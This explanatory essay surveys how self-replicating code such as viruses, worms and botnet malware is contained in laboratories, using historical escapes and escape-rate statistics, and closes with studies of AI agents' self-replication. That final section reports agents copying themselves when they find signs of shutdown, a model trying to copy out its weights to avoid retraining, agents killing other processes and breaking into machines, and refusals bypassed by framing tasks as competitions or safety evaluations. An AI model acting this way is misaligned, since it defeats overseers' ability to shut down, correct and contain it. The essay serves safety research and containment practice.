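Calgary's students wrote their own malware, so they did not need samples from elsewhere. ITBusiness.ca reported that universities in the United States and Europe already taught courses on malware, but that Calgary's course had students create it.

Much of the antivirus industry objected to the University of Calgary's virus-writing course. Virus Bulletin (2003), a trade publication, accused the university of "barking up the very wrong tree". AVIEN and a related early-warning group argued in a joint statement, reported by eWeek, that students could dissect the many viruses already on the internet. Graham Cluley of Sophos told Times Higher Education that there were already 80,000 viruses and the world did not need more escaping from universities. He said his staff had never needed to write a new virus to stop malicious code. Some companies said they would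 not hire people who had taken the course, according to the news digest *Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003).

John Aycock, who taught the course, argued that people who want to stop viruses should be able to write one. eWeek's *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class* quoted the university's press release, in which he said that developing countermeasures requires knowing how malware works and how its creators think. In 2005 he added spam and spyware to the course, as Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005) reported.

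Cluley's evidence shows that people can become good antivirus researchers without writing viruses. But it doesn't compare students who learned by writing viruses with students who didn't, so it can't establish that writing one is a bad way to learn.

The critics had a stronger argument about containment, because antivirus products can already detect most captured viruses but have no signature for one that a student wrote last week. Calgary's rules partly dealt with this by requiring every self-copying program to include at least one mechanism to stop it working outside the laboratory's machines or after December 2003. That was a sensible extra precaution, but the room still had to contain any virus whose mechanism failed.

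A locked room also cannot stop a student from rewriting a virus at home, so Aycock and Barker spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before anyone entered the laboratory. Students had to sign an agreement drawn up by the university's lawyers, and those who declined could transfer to another course without penalty. They worked in pairs, and a computer would not start a session until both partners had entered their passwords, so a student could misuse it only if the other partner cooperated or failed to notice.

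Staff inspected the laboratory several times a week, and nobody watched the camera pictures as they came in, so the pictures could help investigate an incident but not prevent one. This was lighter supervision than the public might have expected, because Barker, who headed the department, had told Times Higher Education that the facilities would be locked and staffed.

### Why isolation was no longer enough

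In the 2000s, criminals increasingly organised infected computers into botnets, networks of machines that receive commands from a controller. On an isolated machine, botnet malware cannot reach its controller and will almost certainly not behave normally, so researchers may have nothing to study. But if they give it full internet access, it may send spam, attack websites or infect other people's computers. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes this dilemma.

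Researchers could still answer some questions offline. In 2010, a team led by Joan Calvet built a botnet of 3,000 machines inside a laboratory and practised taking it down. They had to supply their own imitation of the controller, which was enough to test a takedown but would not have revealed what orders real criminals were sending.

Malware may stay inactive even with internet access. Rossow and colleagues ran 10,670 samples with partial access, and only 4,235 showed any network activity. Some of the others were inactive because their control servers had shut down or security organisations had taken them over.

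Researchers who want something between full access and none can make a separate choice for each connection:

| Choice | What the malware receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | No reply | The malware may stop before doing anything of interest. |
| Redirect it to a decoy | A reply from another machine in the laboratory | The decoy may become infected and needs containing too. |
| Answer it with a simulated service | A reply from a program that imitates, for example, a mail server | Small errors in the imitation can change how the malware behaves. |
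| Rate-limit it | A real reply, but fewer or slower connections | One message may be enough to do harm. |
| Let it pass | A real reply | Outsiders bear the cost of any mistake. |

A laboratory can also let a connection through but alter its contents, for instance to remove a harmful command. This takes more work, because the researchers have to understand the malware's messages well enough to change them without disrupting the communication.

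### Potemkin

Vrable, Ma and colleagues built the Potemkin honeyfarm at the University of California, San Diego (*Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm*, 2005). A honeyfarm is a large collection of decoy computers that researchers leave open to attack so that they can study what infects them. Potemkin covered about 64,000 internet addresses with ten servers, while the largest comparable system the team knew of used 40 servers to cover 2,000.

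The system created each decoy only when a message arrived at its address. A gateway received the message and passed it to a server, which copied a ready-made virtual machine in about half a second. The copies shared memory until they began to differ, so each needed little of its own. The gateway also filtered out repeated probes from the same source. In a simulation with recorded traffic, this cut the peak number of virtual machines from 62,960 to 1,745 when each one stayed active for five minutes after its last message.

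The gateway was the only physical connection between the decoys and the internet, so it could check every outgoing message against its rules. One rule let a decoy send messages only to outside addresses that had recently contacted it. Another redirected forbidden messages into the honeyfarm, where a new decoy took on the address the malware was trying to reach. A worm could then spread from decoy to decoy as if it were on the real internet.

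Combining these two rules created a way out:

1. Outside computer X infects decoy A with one worm, and outside computer Y infects decoy B with another.
2. The worm on B tries to infect an outside machine that happens to have A's address. The gateway keeps the attempt inside, and A now carries both worms.
3. A may still send messages to X, because X contacted it first. It can therefore infect X with the worm that came from Y.

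An outside computer that sent the lab a worm was already infected, but Vrable and colleagues held that this gave them no right to pass it a second one. They therefore gave each new contact from outside its own separate imitation of the internet, called a universe. The gateway kept redirected messages within the universe where they started, so lab machines in different universes could not infect each other.

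Keeping infections separate made it harder to study malware that depends on other malware. The worm Nimda, for example, used an opening that an earlier worm, Code Red II, had left. Vrable and colleagues therefore proposed universes where researchers could mix chosen infections.

In a live run, Potemkin created more than 2,100 virtual machines in ten minutes. This shows that the design could handle real traffic, though the prototype still suffered crashes and overloads. The run shows much less about containment because Vrable and colleagues reported no infected decoys, so it did not seriously test the rules for outgoing messages. They described decoys answering probes and infection attempts from the Slammer worm, but the attempts failed because the decoys did not run the program it attacked.

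### GQ

GQ began as a honeyfarm for worms at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. The paper *GQ* (Cui, Paxson and Weaver, 2006) describes an early version that watched a quarter of a million internet addresses. In early 2006 it caught 66 different worms. Some took only a few seconds to spread from one decoy to the next, but one took more than seven and a half minutes, so a researcher who stopped that run after five minutes might have concluded that the worm did not spread.

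As worms became less common, Kreibich and colleagues turned GQ into a general laboratory for running malware. Each infected machine had its own channel to a central gateway. When the malware opened a connection, the gateway queried a second machine, the containment server, for the rule to apply. Because the rules were on a separate machine, researchers could change them for one experiment without disturbing the others.

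The researchers developed the rules for each new sample in stages:

1. They blocked all egress (traffic leaving the experiment) and sent every outgoing connection to a server that accepted anything but gave no meaningful answer.
2. They studied what the malware had tried to send and worked out which connections were requests for instructions.
3. They allowed only those, as narrowly as they could. They might permit web requests that followed one particular pattern, for example, but not web traffic in general.
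4. They ran the sample again and repeated the process until it worked with only its control connection open.

Blocking all outside connections first and then allowing selected ones is safer than starting with open access and blocking whatever looks dangerous, because unexpected connections are blocked by default. This approach suits AI agents for the same reason.

A malware sample may need little outside contact to keep working. In one of GQ's activity reports, a machine infected with the spam program Grum made about 145,700 connections. GQ let 682 of them, less than half a percent, out to the controller and sent nearly all the rest to an imitation mail server. It was less strict with encrypted traffic from Rustock, another spam program. GQ could alter Rustock's ordinary web requests, but it let 287 encrypted connections through without restricting their destination. A gateway normally cannot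 read encrypted traffic, so it has to judge such connections by their destination, timing and volume. This is a bigger limitation now that most web traffic is encrypted.

In June 2008, default blocking stopped attacks from machines that Kreibich and colleagues were running as part of the Storm botnet. The machines passed messages between other machines in the botnet, and someone was trying to use them to plant malicious code on websites. The attempts got no further than the laboratory's own server because nobody had permitted that kind of connection. Articles at the time often said that this part of the botnet did not attack anyone, so rules based on those descriptions would have let the attempts through.

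In June 2009 GQ's machines unexpectedly appeared on a blacklist of spam sources, which suggested that containment had failed. No spam had escaped, but the researchers had let the spam program Waledac send a single test email to a Google server, because the program stopped working if it did not receive Google's usual greeting. Waledac's own greeting contained an unusual word that Google recognised as a sign of infection, and this led to the listing. Kreibich and colleagues then stopped allowing even test messages.

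They then improved the imitation mail server so that it fetched the greeting from the real server and passed it on to the malware. The malware no longer contacted Google directly, although the laboratory still did. The imitation server also sometimes applied the official rules for email too strictly, rejecting spam programs that broke them before they had sent any message text.

Some malware shut down when it detected a virtual machine, so GQ ran these samples on physical PCs with remotely controlled power switches. After a run, a controller restarted the PC and copied a clean system onto it over the network, which took about six minutes. A slower method restored the system from a copy in a hidden section of the PC's own disk. The network method is safer because malware with full control of the PC might be able to alter the copy on its disk.

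Kreibich and colleagues were too confident that tight rules could guarantee the safety of outsiders as long as researchers could tell attacks apart from requests for instructions. They assumed that malware could not break out of a virtual machine, and they acknowledged that GQ had no automatic way to test whether a set of rules worked as intended. They did check GQ's activity reports and watch the blacklists, which is how they noticed the Waledac problem.

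Botlab, another system for studying spam, blocked connections to risky services and limited how much its samples could send. But its researchers concluded that even a harmless-looking message to a controller might cause other infected computers to do damage, and that no filter at the laboratory could prevent this, so they stopped adding new samples.

### Shared testbeds

DETER, a testbed based at the University of Southern California, let outside researchers run security experiments on shared machines. Kreibich and colleagues grouped it with systems that kept malware off the public internet entirely. Before each experiment, the researchers and DETER's operators agreed on a containment policy, so every plan was reviewed by people with no stake in the results. This approach also relied on both sides predicting what the malware would do, and experts could easily be wrong about that, as they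 were with Storm.

*Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds* (2014), by Alwabel, Shi and colleagues at the same university, proposed software that would contain live malware automatically, so that even novices could experiment safely. Automation would help with the long manual work that GQ required, but novices are less likely to notice when an automatic rule is wrong.

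### How many researchers described their containment

Rossow and colleagues examined 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. Containment was relevant to 28 of them. It did not apply to the others, for example because researchers had rebuilt the malware to control its network access.

| Containment in the 28 papers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 20 | 71% |
| Used | 6 | 21% |
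| Deliberately not used | 2 | 7% |

Papers at leading conferences did only slightly better. Of the 11 to which the question applied, seven did not mention containment.

The survey assessed only what researchers reported about containment. Rossow and colleagues gave papers the benefit of the doubt and looked for details in related technical reports, but they did not ask the researchers themselves. Some of the 20 teams that did not describe their containment probably had good measures and left them out to save space, but a reviewer could not have distinguished them from teams that had none. Two of the surveyors, Kreibich and Vern Paxson, had also built GQ, so they had both an interest in the subject and unusual experience of it.

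At a minimum, Rossow and colleagues asked experimenters to redirect spam and infection attempts, to block floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target, and to explain in their papers how containment might have changed the results. Rossow's team had seen spam programs stop working when a local server accepted every message. A paper that called such a program inactive without mentioning the server would mislead its readers.

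### Accidental releases

Kleiner, Aycock and Barker, Vrable and colleagues, and Kreibich and colleagues reported no live samples escaping from the laboratories they described. GQ's record is the strongest evidence because it covers six years and includes an embarrassing false alarm. Calgary's record covers only one term, and Kleiner was a visitor who would have had no way of knowing about an escape.

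The lack of reported escapes is weak evidence that these laboratories rarely leaked. Everyone who described the laboratories, except Kleiner, had built them, and most of the malware researchers in the 2012 survey did not discuss containment. An antivirus company that released a virus by accident would also have had strong commercial reasons not to report it.

Even an honest laboratory might not have known that a sample had escaped, because most of its samples were already spreading elsewhere and an escaped copy would have looked like any other. Experimenters who write their own code can recognise it elsewhere, as Duff did. They can also put a different harmless marker in each stored copy, so that anyone who finds a stray one can trace it to the original copy and the person responsible for it.

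## Other escapes, and what the record can show

Popular histories tend to list every famous virus and worm together. Scientific American, for example, described Creeper as a virus that infected the Arpanet, although it ran only on machines whose operators had installed the software it needed. Anyone looking for lessons about containment has to separate four kinds of case: an escape from an experiment, a deliberate release that spread more than its author expected, a weapon that spread beyond its target, and contaminated distribution, in which a company unknowingly ships infected products.

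### An escape: Dellinger's Apple II viruses

In the early 1980s Joe Dellinger, a student at Texas A&M University, wrote a virus for the Apple II to see how quickly it would spread through his own floppy disks. In *An ancient computer virus*, Dellinger (1987) recalled keeping it under strict quarantine. He meant it only to check for damage and incompatible software, copy itself, and add 1 to a counter on each new disk.

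His first version had obvious side effects, so he gave up on it. The second seemed to have none, and several friends deliberately infected their own disks to help test it. One of them then went to graduate school at the University of Illinois and took copies along. Apple II users there found that the graphics in their pirated copies of the game Congo had started to smear. Whenever they found a working copy to replace theirs, it stopped working too.

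Dellinger's group sent Illinois an "immunizer" program as a cure for the game. They worried that the second virus would spread faster than the cure, so they also wrote a third, without the fault, to displace it. Walker had rejected a similar plan for ANIMAL. Dellinger's plan appears to have worked, but it put another uncontrolled virus on the disks of people who had not agreed to either one. In about 1985 a destructive virus began erasing disks in an Illinois computer laboratory. Some disks crashed instead of being erased, and investigators found that these already carried Dellinger's third virus.

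Dellinger's two accounts of the escape differ. In 1987 he wrote that friends had let the virus out before he had perfected it. In 1991 he wrote that they had infected their disks as part of the test, which would mean that the experiment had grown without anyone extending the quarantine to cover it. He was also unsure of the date, which Apple II History gives as December 1981. He thought the virus had probably died out because it infected only unmodified copies of one version of the operating system, and these became rare.

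### Two releases: the Christmas Tree EXEC and the Internet Census

The Christmas Tree EXEC was a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen. It also read two files listing the user's correspondents and mailed a copy of itself to each person listed. Virus Bulletin (1990) reported that it was written in 1987 by a student in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, West Germany, who said he had meant to greet friends within his university.

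The first known infection was on 9 December. The program crossed from a European academic network to an American one, reached IBM's internal network on 15 December and brought it to a standstill two days later. The timing at IBM is uncertain, because a company spokeswoman said the program spread there on 11 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?*. Time reported that somebody at IBM announced a warning over the public address system, but too late to stop the mail system from crashing.

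*Merry christma* (Capek, Chess and colleagues, 2003) classed the program as an early network worm, although a person had to run each copy. Its reproduction number (R) was roughly the number of addresses in a recipient's files multiplied by the share of recipients who ran it. With 50 addresses, R exceeds 1 if more than 2 percent of recipients run the program. The student could have greeted his friends with an ordinary message, or had the program send copies only to addresses at his own university.

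On 21 December Ross Patterson, a user of the American network, explained why the program could not spread on the internet. It needed many machines able to run it, a mail system that delivered runnable files to people who had not asked for them, and a ready supply of addresses. Frantz (1999) reposted this list with some irony in *Melissa won't be at the Mozilla.org party*, just after the Melissa virus had spread by email. Patterson was right in 1987, but his argument, like Ray's comparison of Tierra to email, depended on other people's software, which later changed.

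The Internet Census of 2012 was a much more careful release. An anonymous researcher, who published *Internet Census 2012* under the name Carna Botnet, logged in to other people's routers and television boxes with default or empty passwords and used them to survey the internet. In a trial, each newly found device searched for more. The researcher had calculated that one device would find another within an hour, so the number would double about every hour and reach 100,000 in 16.5 hours. The researcher stopped the automatic installation at about 30,000 devices. In the full survey, the program ran on about 420,000.

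The program ran at the lowest priority, had a watchdog to stop it if anything went wrong, and came with a note giving a contact address. The author left out rarer types of device because these included industrial controls and door security systems. Restarting a device erased the program, but the author checked every address daily and reinstalled it. Restarts therefore limited how long each copy lasted, but not how many copies there were. Because restarts erased the program, the author could easily end the experiment by no longer reinstalling it.

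The author had also planned not to interfere with the devices' normal operation, but that changed when a malicious program called Aidra appeared on one of them. To keep Aidra out, the author's program began shutting off the devices' remote login service and adding firewall rules where it could. Restarting a device undid these changes too.

CAIDA, a group that measures internet traffic, recorded a surge of probes that matched the author's published logs. It also found that the logs wrongly listed many unused addresses as active. SecurityWeek reported the author's statements that no device was harmed and that the network has shut down, but there is no comparable check on either. Mark Schloesser of the security company Rapid7 told SecurityWeek that collecting data this way was "highly illegal in most countries". The precautions did not make up for using the devices without their owners' consent.

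### A weapon beyond its target: Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers, and its target was probably a single facility in Iran. VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reported it in June 2010, a year after the earliest infection that investigators later found. Each copy kept a history of the computers in its chain of infection. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* used these histories to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations.

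By late September 2010 Symantec had also counted about 100,000 infected computers contacting the worm's control servers, about 60 percent of them in Iran. This count and the figure from the histories are both too low, because the histories came only from samples that Symantec had obtained and many infected computers could not reach the servers.

Stuxnet had several limits on spreading by USB stick:

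- A stick deleted its copy after infecting three computers.
- A computer infected new sticks only while its own infection was less than 21 days old.
- All copying to sticks stopped on 24 June 2012.

The first limit applied to each stick, but a computer could infect any number of sticks in its 21 days. If a computer infected two sticks, and each stick then infected three computers, R would be 6. If every stick reached its limit, R on this route would stay below 1 only if computers infected, on average, fewer than one stick for every three computers.

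The final date, which Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* marked, applied only to spreading by USB drive. Two of the worm's methods of spreading over a local network had their own cutoffs, one in June 2011 and the other in January 2030. An experimenter who relies on an expiry date should check that it covers every way the code can copy itself.

Symantec attributed the spread beyond the five organisations to those organisations' work with partners. It also suggested that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach computers with no network connection. If so, the limits did not fail, because they were meant to reduce unwanted spread without preventing the attack. An experimenter does not need to accept unwanted spread in this way.

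### Contaminated distribution

Companies have often shipped viruses without knowing it. Rosenberger (1992) recorded news reports that the computer maker Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 machines carrying Michelangelo, a virus that could erase hard disks. The virus apparently came from a subcontractor, and a customer found it. Intel shipped more than 800 infected floppy disks with its LANSpool software, according to Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*.

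In 1995 a virus called Concept spread through Microsoft Word documents, which most people thought of as data. *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Microsoft had sent the virus to hardware manufacturers on a CD-ROM for testing Windows 95. The Independent called this the worst case of a virus spread by CD-ROM. Virus Bulletin (1995) reported that Digital Equipment Corporation had also distributed Concept on a disk for conference delegates. It also reported that PC Magazine in Britain had mailed out another virus, Sampo.

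Digital sent its customers clean documents and a removal tool, and PC Magazine sent an alert and a similar tool. Both knew who had received the disks, so they could contact those people, but they didn't know where the viruses had spread from there. Neither was experimenting with viruses, but routine distribution can spread a test virus just as easily, as Duff discovered.

### The cases together

| Year, program and setting | Kind | Precautions | What failed | Extent | How people noticed | How it ended |
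|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971: Creeper, Arpanet | No escape reported | Ran only where operators had installed RSEXEC | Nothing reported | At most 28 machines | Not applicable | Reaper terminated the copies |
| 1975: ANIMAL, Univac mainframes | Release | File checks, one copy per directory | No limit on directories or machines | Numerous sites | The game ran in place of users' programs | A new operating system stopped the copying |
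| By 1980: Xerox worm, office network | Escape within the building | Size limit, no disk driver, stop packet | The limit did not count crashed machines | About 100 machines | Staff found crashed machines | Stop packet |
| Early 1980s: Dellinger's second virus, Apple II disks | Escape | Quarantine of his own disks | A friend took copies to another university | Unknown | A game's graphics smeared | A third virus apparently displaced it |
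| 1983: Cohen's virus, shared university computer | No escape reported | Permission, manual infection, traces | Nothing reported | Full rights in all five runs | Cohen announced the results | Cohen cleaned the files |
| 1987: Duff's first virus, Bell Labs | Release, then escape | Searched one directory at a time | Software distribution carried it | 466 files on 46 systems | Duff tracked it; later, programs crashed | Clean-up, then a recurrence |
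| 1987: Christmas Tree EXEC, academic and IBM networks | Release | None known | It mailed itself to every address it found | At least three networks | Mail overload | The standstill was temporary |
| 1988: Morris worm, internet | Release | Faulty duplicate check | Copies piled up | One thousand to several thousand machines | Overloaded machines | Repairs and restarts |
| 1991–92: Michelangelo, new computers and disks | Contaminated distribution | None known | Suppliers shipped infected products | Up to 500 computers and over 800 disks | A customer found it on a computer | Not known |
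| 1995: Concept, Microsoft and Digital disks | Contaminated distribution | None known | Infected documents went out on the disks | Unknown | Not known | Digital sent clean copies and a removal tool |
| 1996–97: Networked Tierra | Excess traffic, no known escape of copies | Simulated machine, limits per organism | No limit on total traffic | Up to half of all traffic at some sites | Crashes and a complaint | Withdrawal to one institute, though a later wide test also overloaded links |
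| 2009–10: Stuxnet, industrial sites | Weapon | Limits per USB stick, stop dates | No limit on the total | About 100,000 computers | A security company reported it | USB copying stopped in 2012 |
| 2012: Internet Census, routers and television boxes | Release | Low priority, erased by restarts, some devices excluded | Owners had not agreed | About 420,000 devices | The author published it | The author reported shutting it down |

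Only three of these thirteen cases involve an escape from an experiment, and the largest of those is known to have reached about 100 machines. Seven others could be counted as escapes, some involving hundreds of thousands of machines, but the programs in the two largest cases, Stuxnet and the Internet Census, were meant to reach other people's computers. The total of ten is therefore not evidence that containment usually fails.

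Mixing the cases also makes precautions look useless, because Stuxnet and the Census had some of the most elaborate limits and spread the furthest. Their developers chose limits that allowed wide spread. But leaving out every release would discard the Morris worm's evidence about growth limits. The infected disks provide no evidence about growth limits or laboratory isolation, but they show the need to check what leaves a building.

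### The missing denominator

An escape rate is the number of escapes divided by the number of experiments, and nobody knows either number for self-replicating code. No register of experiments exists. Dellinger's experiment was a private project, which he described about five years later in a message to a mailing list. CKnow's *Chapter 5 Apple Virus* noted that few people seem to have heard of it until long afterwards. Many other students may have tried the same thing, with or without an escape, and never mentioned it.

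Harmless escapes are especially easy to miss. Nobody at Illinois noticed Dellinger's third virus until a destructive virus led people to examine their disks. The escape of his second virus might also have gone unnoticed if it had not spoiled a popular game.

People who knew of an escape often had reasons to keep quiet. Companies could lose customers, and the Census author risked prosecution. Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* reported that early players of Core War had an unspoken vow not to reveal details of the game because they feared what such programs could do on connected computers. The vow was not universal, since the inventors of Darwin had made their game's rules public in the early 1970s.

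Accounts of well-known cases also accumulate errors. Walker watched the story of ANIMAL turn into an urban legend, with new details at each telling. Virus Bulletin corrected newspaper reports that Concept displayed a message, since the text was only a comment in its code.

Leaving out experiments that went well makes the recorded escape rate too high, while missing escapes makes it too low. Three known escapes would be a rate of 10 percent in 30 experiments, but 0.1 percent in 3,000. If people had also missed nine escapes for every one they noticed, the 0.1 percent would rise to 1 percent. Most of the cases in the table are there because something went wrong, so the table cannot narrow this range.

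It is also unclear what counts as one experiment. Cohen made five short runs, while GQ ran malware for six years. Escape rates per run and per month of operation could rank the two differently.

### The rule of three

A laboratory that counts all its own runs can do better. Suppose each run has the same probability p of an escape, and n independent runs produce none. The probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 percent:

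(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 300 runs without an escape, the upper bound on the escape rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, 300 runs would pass without an escape only about 4.9 percent of the time (0.99^300). The true rate may be far below 1 percent, but 300 runs alone are not enough to establish that. At a rate of 1 percent, another 300 runs would produce three escapes on average.

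| Runs without an escape | Rule of three | Exact 95 percent bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even if none of Cohen's five runs leaked, the escape rate could therefore be almost one in two. If one escape occurs in 300 runs, the rule no longer applies, and the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory notices every escape. If it notices only half of them, the bound for 300 clean runs doubles to 2 percent, and if it notices one in ten, the bound is about 10 percent. A laboratory can estimate the share it notices by sending harmless marked files past its barriers and counting how many its monitoring detects.

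It is harder to establish that the runs are independent. If 300 runs use the same gateway with the same undiscovered fault, they test that fault far fewer than 300 times, and may not test it at all if none of the programs triggers it. The bound also applies only to similar runs. The absence of escapes by simple viruses is weak evidence that the same containment would hold a program that can search for ways out.

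### Patterns that do not depend on a rate

A single well-documented case can show that a particular failure is possible, however many experiments went unrecorded. Readers cannot infer from the table which failure is most common or whether laboratories have become safer.

Copies often travel by routes that people set up for ordinary work. Dellinger's virus moved with a graduate student, Duff's with a software update, Concept with test documents, and Stuxnet probably through business partners. The pattern appears in Stuxnet and in three of the four kinds of case, so it is probably not limited to careless experimenters.

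Limiting each copy of a program does not limit the total number of copies. ANIMAL put only one copy in each directory, Tierra restricted each organism's use of the network, and Stuxnet limited the number of infections from each USB stick, but all three could keep multiplying.

Expiry dates sometimes work. Szor (2005), in *Strategies of Computer Worms*, described how the Welchia.A worm shut itself down in early 2004, when the number of attacks recorded by a monitoring machine dropped suddenly. But Szor also found that many worms kept running because of bugs in their shutdown routines, and that other people often altered worms to remove the expiry date.

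The same code can spread very differently depending on where it starts. Duff saw this when he moved his virus to a busier machine. Symantec found that the March 2010 version of Stuxnet caused 69 percent of the infections it traced. An almost identical version from April caused far fewer, although attackers had introduced both at the same organisation. The difference may be due to the starting computer or to the small share of samples that Symantec recovered.

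Most of the escapes and releases in the table came to light through side effects such as crashes, overloaded mail or a spoiled game. This is partly because an escape without side effects is unlikely to be recorded. Experimenters should therefore look for copies outside the experiment even when nobody has complained.

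## How self-replication by AI agents is tested

Duff's virus was 331 bytes long and copied itself the same way every time. An AI agent is vastly larger and has to work out how to install itself on each new machine, so it may well fail. Researchers have therefore focused on whether an agent can make a working copy at all. Some test each necessary skill separately, some give the agent access to a second machine, and some require it to break into that machine first.

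### What an agent has to copy

A copy needs the agent's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. It also needs the harness, the ordinary software that lets the model run commands and use tools, since without it the model can only return text. Without instructions, the copy will start up but do nothing until somebody gives it a task. The new machine must have inference software, which loads the weights and runs the model, and usually a powerful graphics processor (GPU).

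Autonomous replication means that an AI agent obtains computing resources and runs a working copy of itself there without human help. The agent has to:

1. Get the use of a suitable machine, by renting one, using access it already has, or breaking in.
2. Transfer the weights, or download them if the developer has published them.
3. Install the inference software and start the model.
4. Install the harness and start it with the instructions.
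5. Keep the copy running, even if the machine restarts or its owner tries to remove it.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) count a replication as successful only if the copy can do everything the original can and keeps running if the original stops. An agent whose model runs on a company's servers cannot meet this standard by copying its harness, because the company can halt the original and every copy by switching off the model. Pan and colleagues therefore chose mainly models with published weights.

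### Capability and the tendency to try

An agent's ability to replicate itself is separate from its tendency to try. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues, who work with the organisation Palisade Research, measured only the ability. They told their agents to replicate, so their results don't show how often an agent would try unprompted.

Tests of an agent's tendency to self-replicate, several of which Air and colleagues summarise, give the agent an opportunity or a motive and record what it does. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of computers and found that more than half attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out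 in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although its measure of replication capability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The tendency seems to depend heavily on the situation the researchers set up.

In a replication experiment, the researcher gives the agent a reason to replicate, so the containment needed depends on the agent's capability. In other experiments, the agent's tendency to replicate unprompted matters more. In one scenario built by Pan and colleagues, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and in some trials it copied itself to another machine without being told to. An agent that has the means to replicate therefore needs containment even if nobody has planned a replication test.

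Experimenters also cannot rely on the model to refuse. In Palisade's tests, the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62 percent of runs against one target, none against a second and 78 percent at the third stage. Air and colleagues attributed the 78 percent rate to the target's name, which appeared in the prompt. They could often get around refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety evaluation.

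### Testing the parts separately

RepliBench (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into its parts. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, copying model weights out of where they are stored, installing a copy on new machines, and persisting there for long periods. The team tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

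Component tests are the easiest to contain. They can run in a sandbox, a closed environment where simulated services replace a real bank or cloud company, and a dummy file can replace the model's weights. Because no run combines all the steps, an agent can succeed without creating a working replicator.

The scores are hard to turn into a chance of replicating. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, where a task counted as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

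1 − (1 − p)^10.

An agent that succeeds at a task in 6.7 percent of single attempts has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Suppose replication required one such task from each of the four areas. An agent with one attempt at each would complete all four about once in 50,000 tries, while an agent with ten attempts at each would do so about once in 16. Component scores don't show which figure is closer to the truth, because that depends on whether the agent notices a failure and can start the step again. The difference also suggests that limiting the number of attempts, which the Xerox worms did not do, would be a simple precaution.

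### Giving the agent a second machine

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole replication process in a single trial, except for breaking into another machine. Their agent was given access to a second device with only basic software on it. It had to log in, find out what was missing, transfer the weights and harness, and start both. A trial succeeded if the new model and agent were running and answered queries. The researchers reset the environment before each trial and ended the trial when the agent declared itself finished or ran out of time. The time limit for the largest models was two hours.

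Eleven of the 32 systems tested could replicate themselves. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. Each system had ten trials, too few to show that the other 21 cannot replicate. A system that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26 percent, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

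OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on separate replication tasks and reported that the models could complete few of the key ones. The harness may explain part of the difference. Pan and colleagues wrote theirs to make the model plan three steps ahead and state what it still lacked, and published it for others to check. A result therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness tested, and experimenters who improve the harness should treat earlier failures as out of date.

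*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as weakly plausible in the Fudan study and weakly implausible in RepliBench. These ratings conflict less than they seem to, because the Fudan agents already had somewhere to put the copy, while RepliBench also tested whether models could obtain resources. A model could therefore do well in the Fudan study and badly on RepliBench. The review is right that neither study shows sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles.

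For safety, the Fudan team ran the experiment in Docker containers on a physical server. Containers keep programs apart but share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A hypervisor gives stronger separation, which matters here because some agents did things nobody had asked for, such as killing other programs that got in their way and scanning the system for useful information. In a harder version of the test, some also replicated despite missing software, a restricted network and too little disk space, so such obstacles are no substitute for isolating the target machine.

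### Testing the whole chain

Air and colleagues added a requirement that the agent break into the target machine before copying itself there. Each run used two containers on a server with GPUs, connected by an isolated network. One container held the agent, and the other held a web application with a single planted weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, obtain login details, take full control of the machine and set up a working copy of itself there. The harness approved every command automatically.

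Models with published weights copied themselves. After breaking in, they started a second agent to do the copying, because a single agent would have run out of space in its context window. Models hosted by Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The rates below exclude refusals.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Took full control of the target | Produced a responding copy |
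|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 0% |
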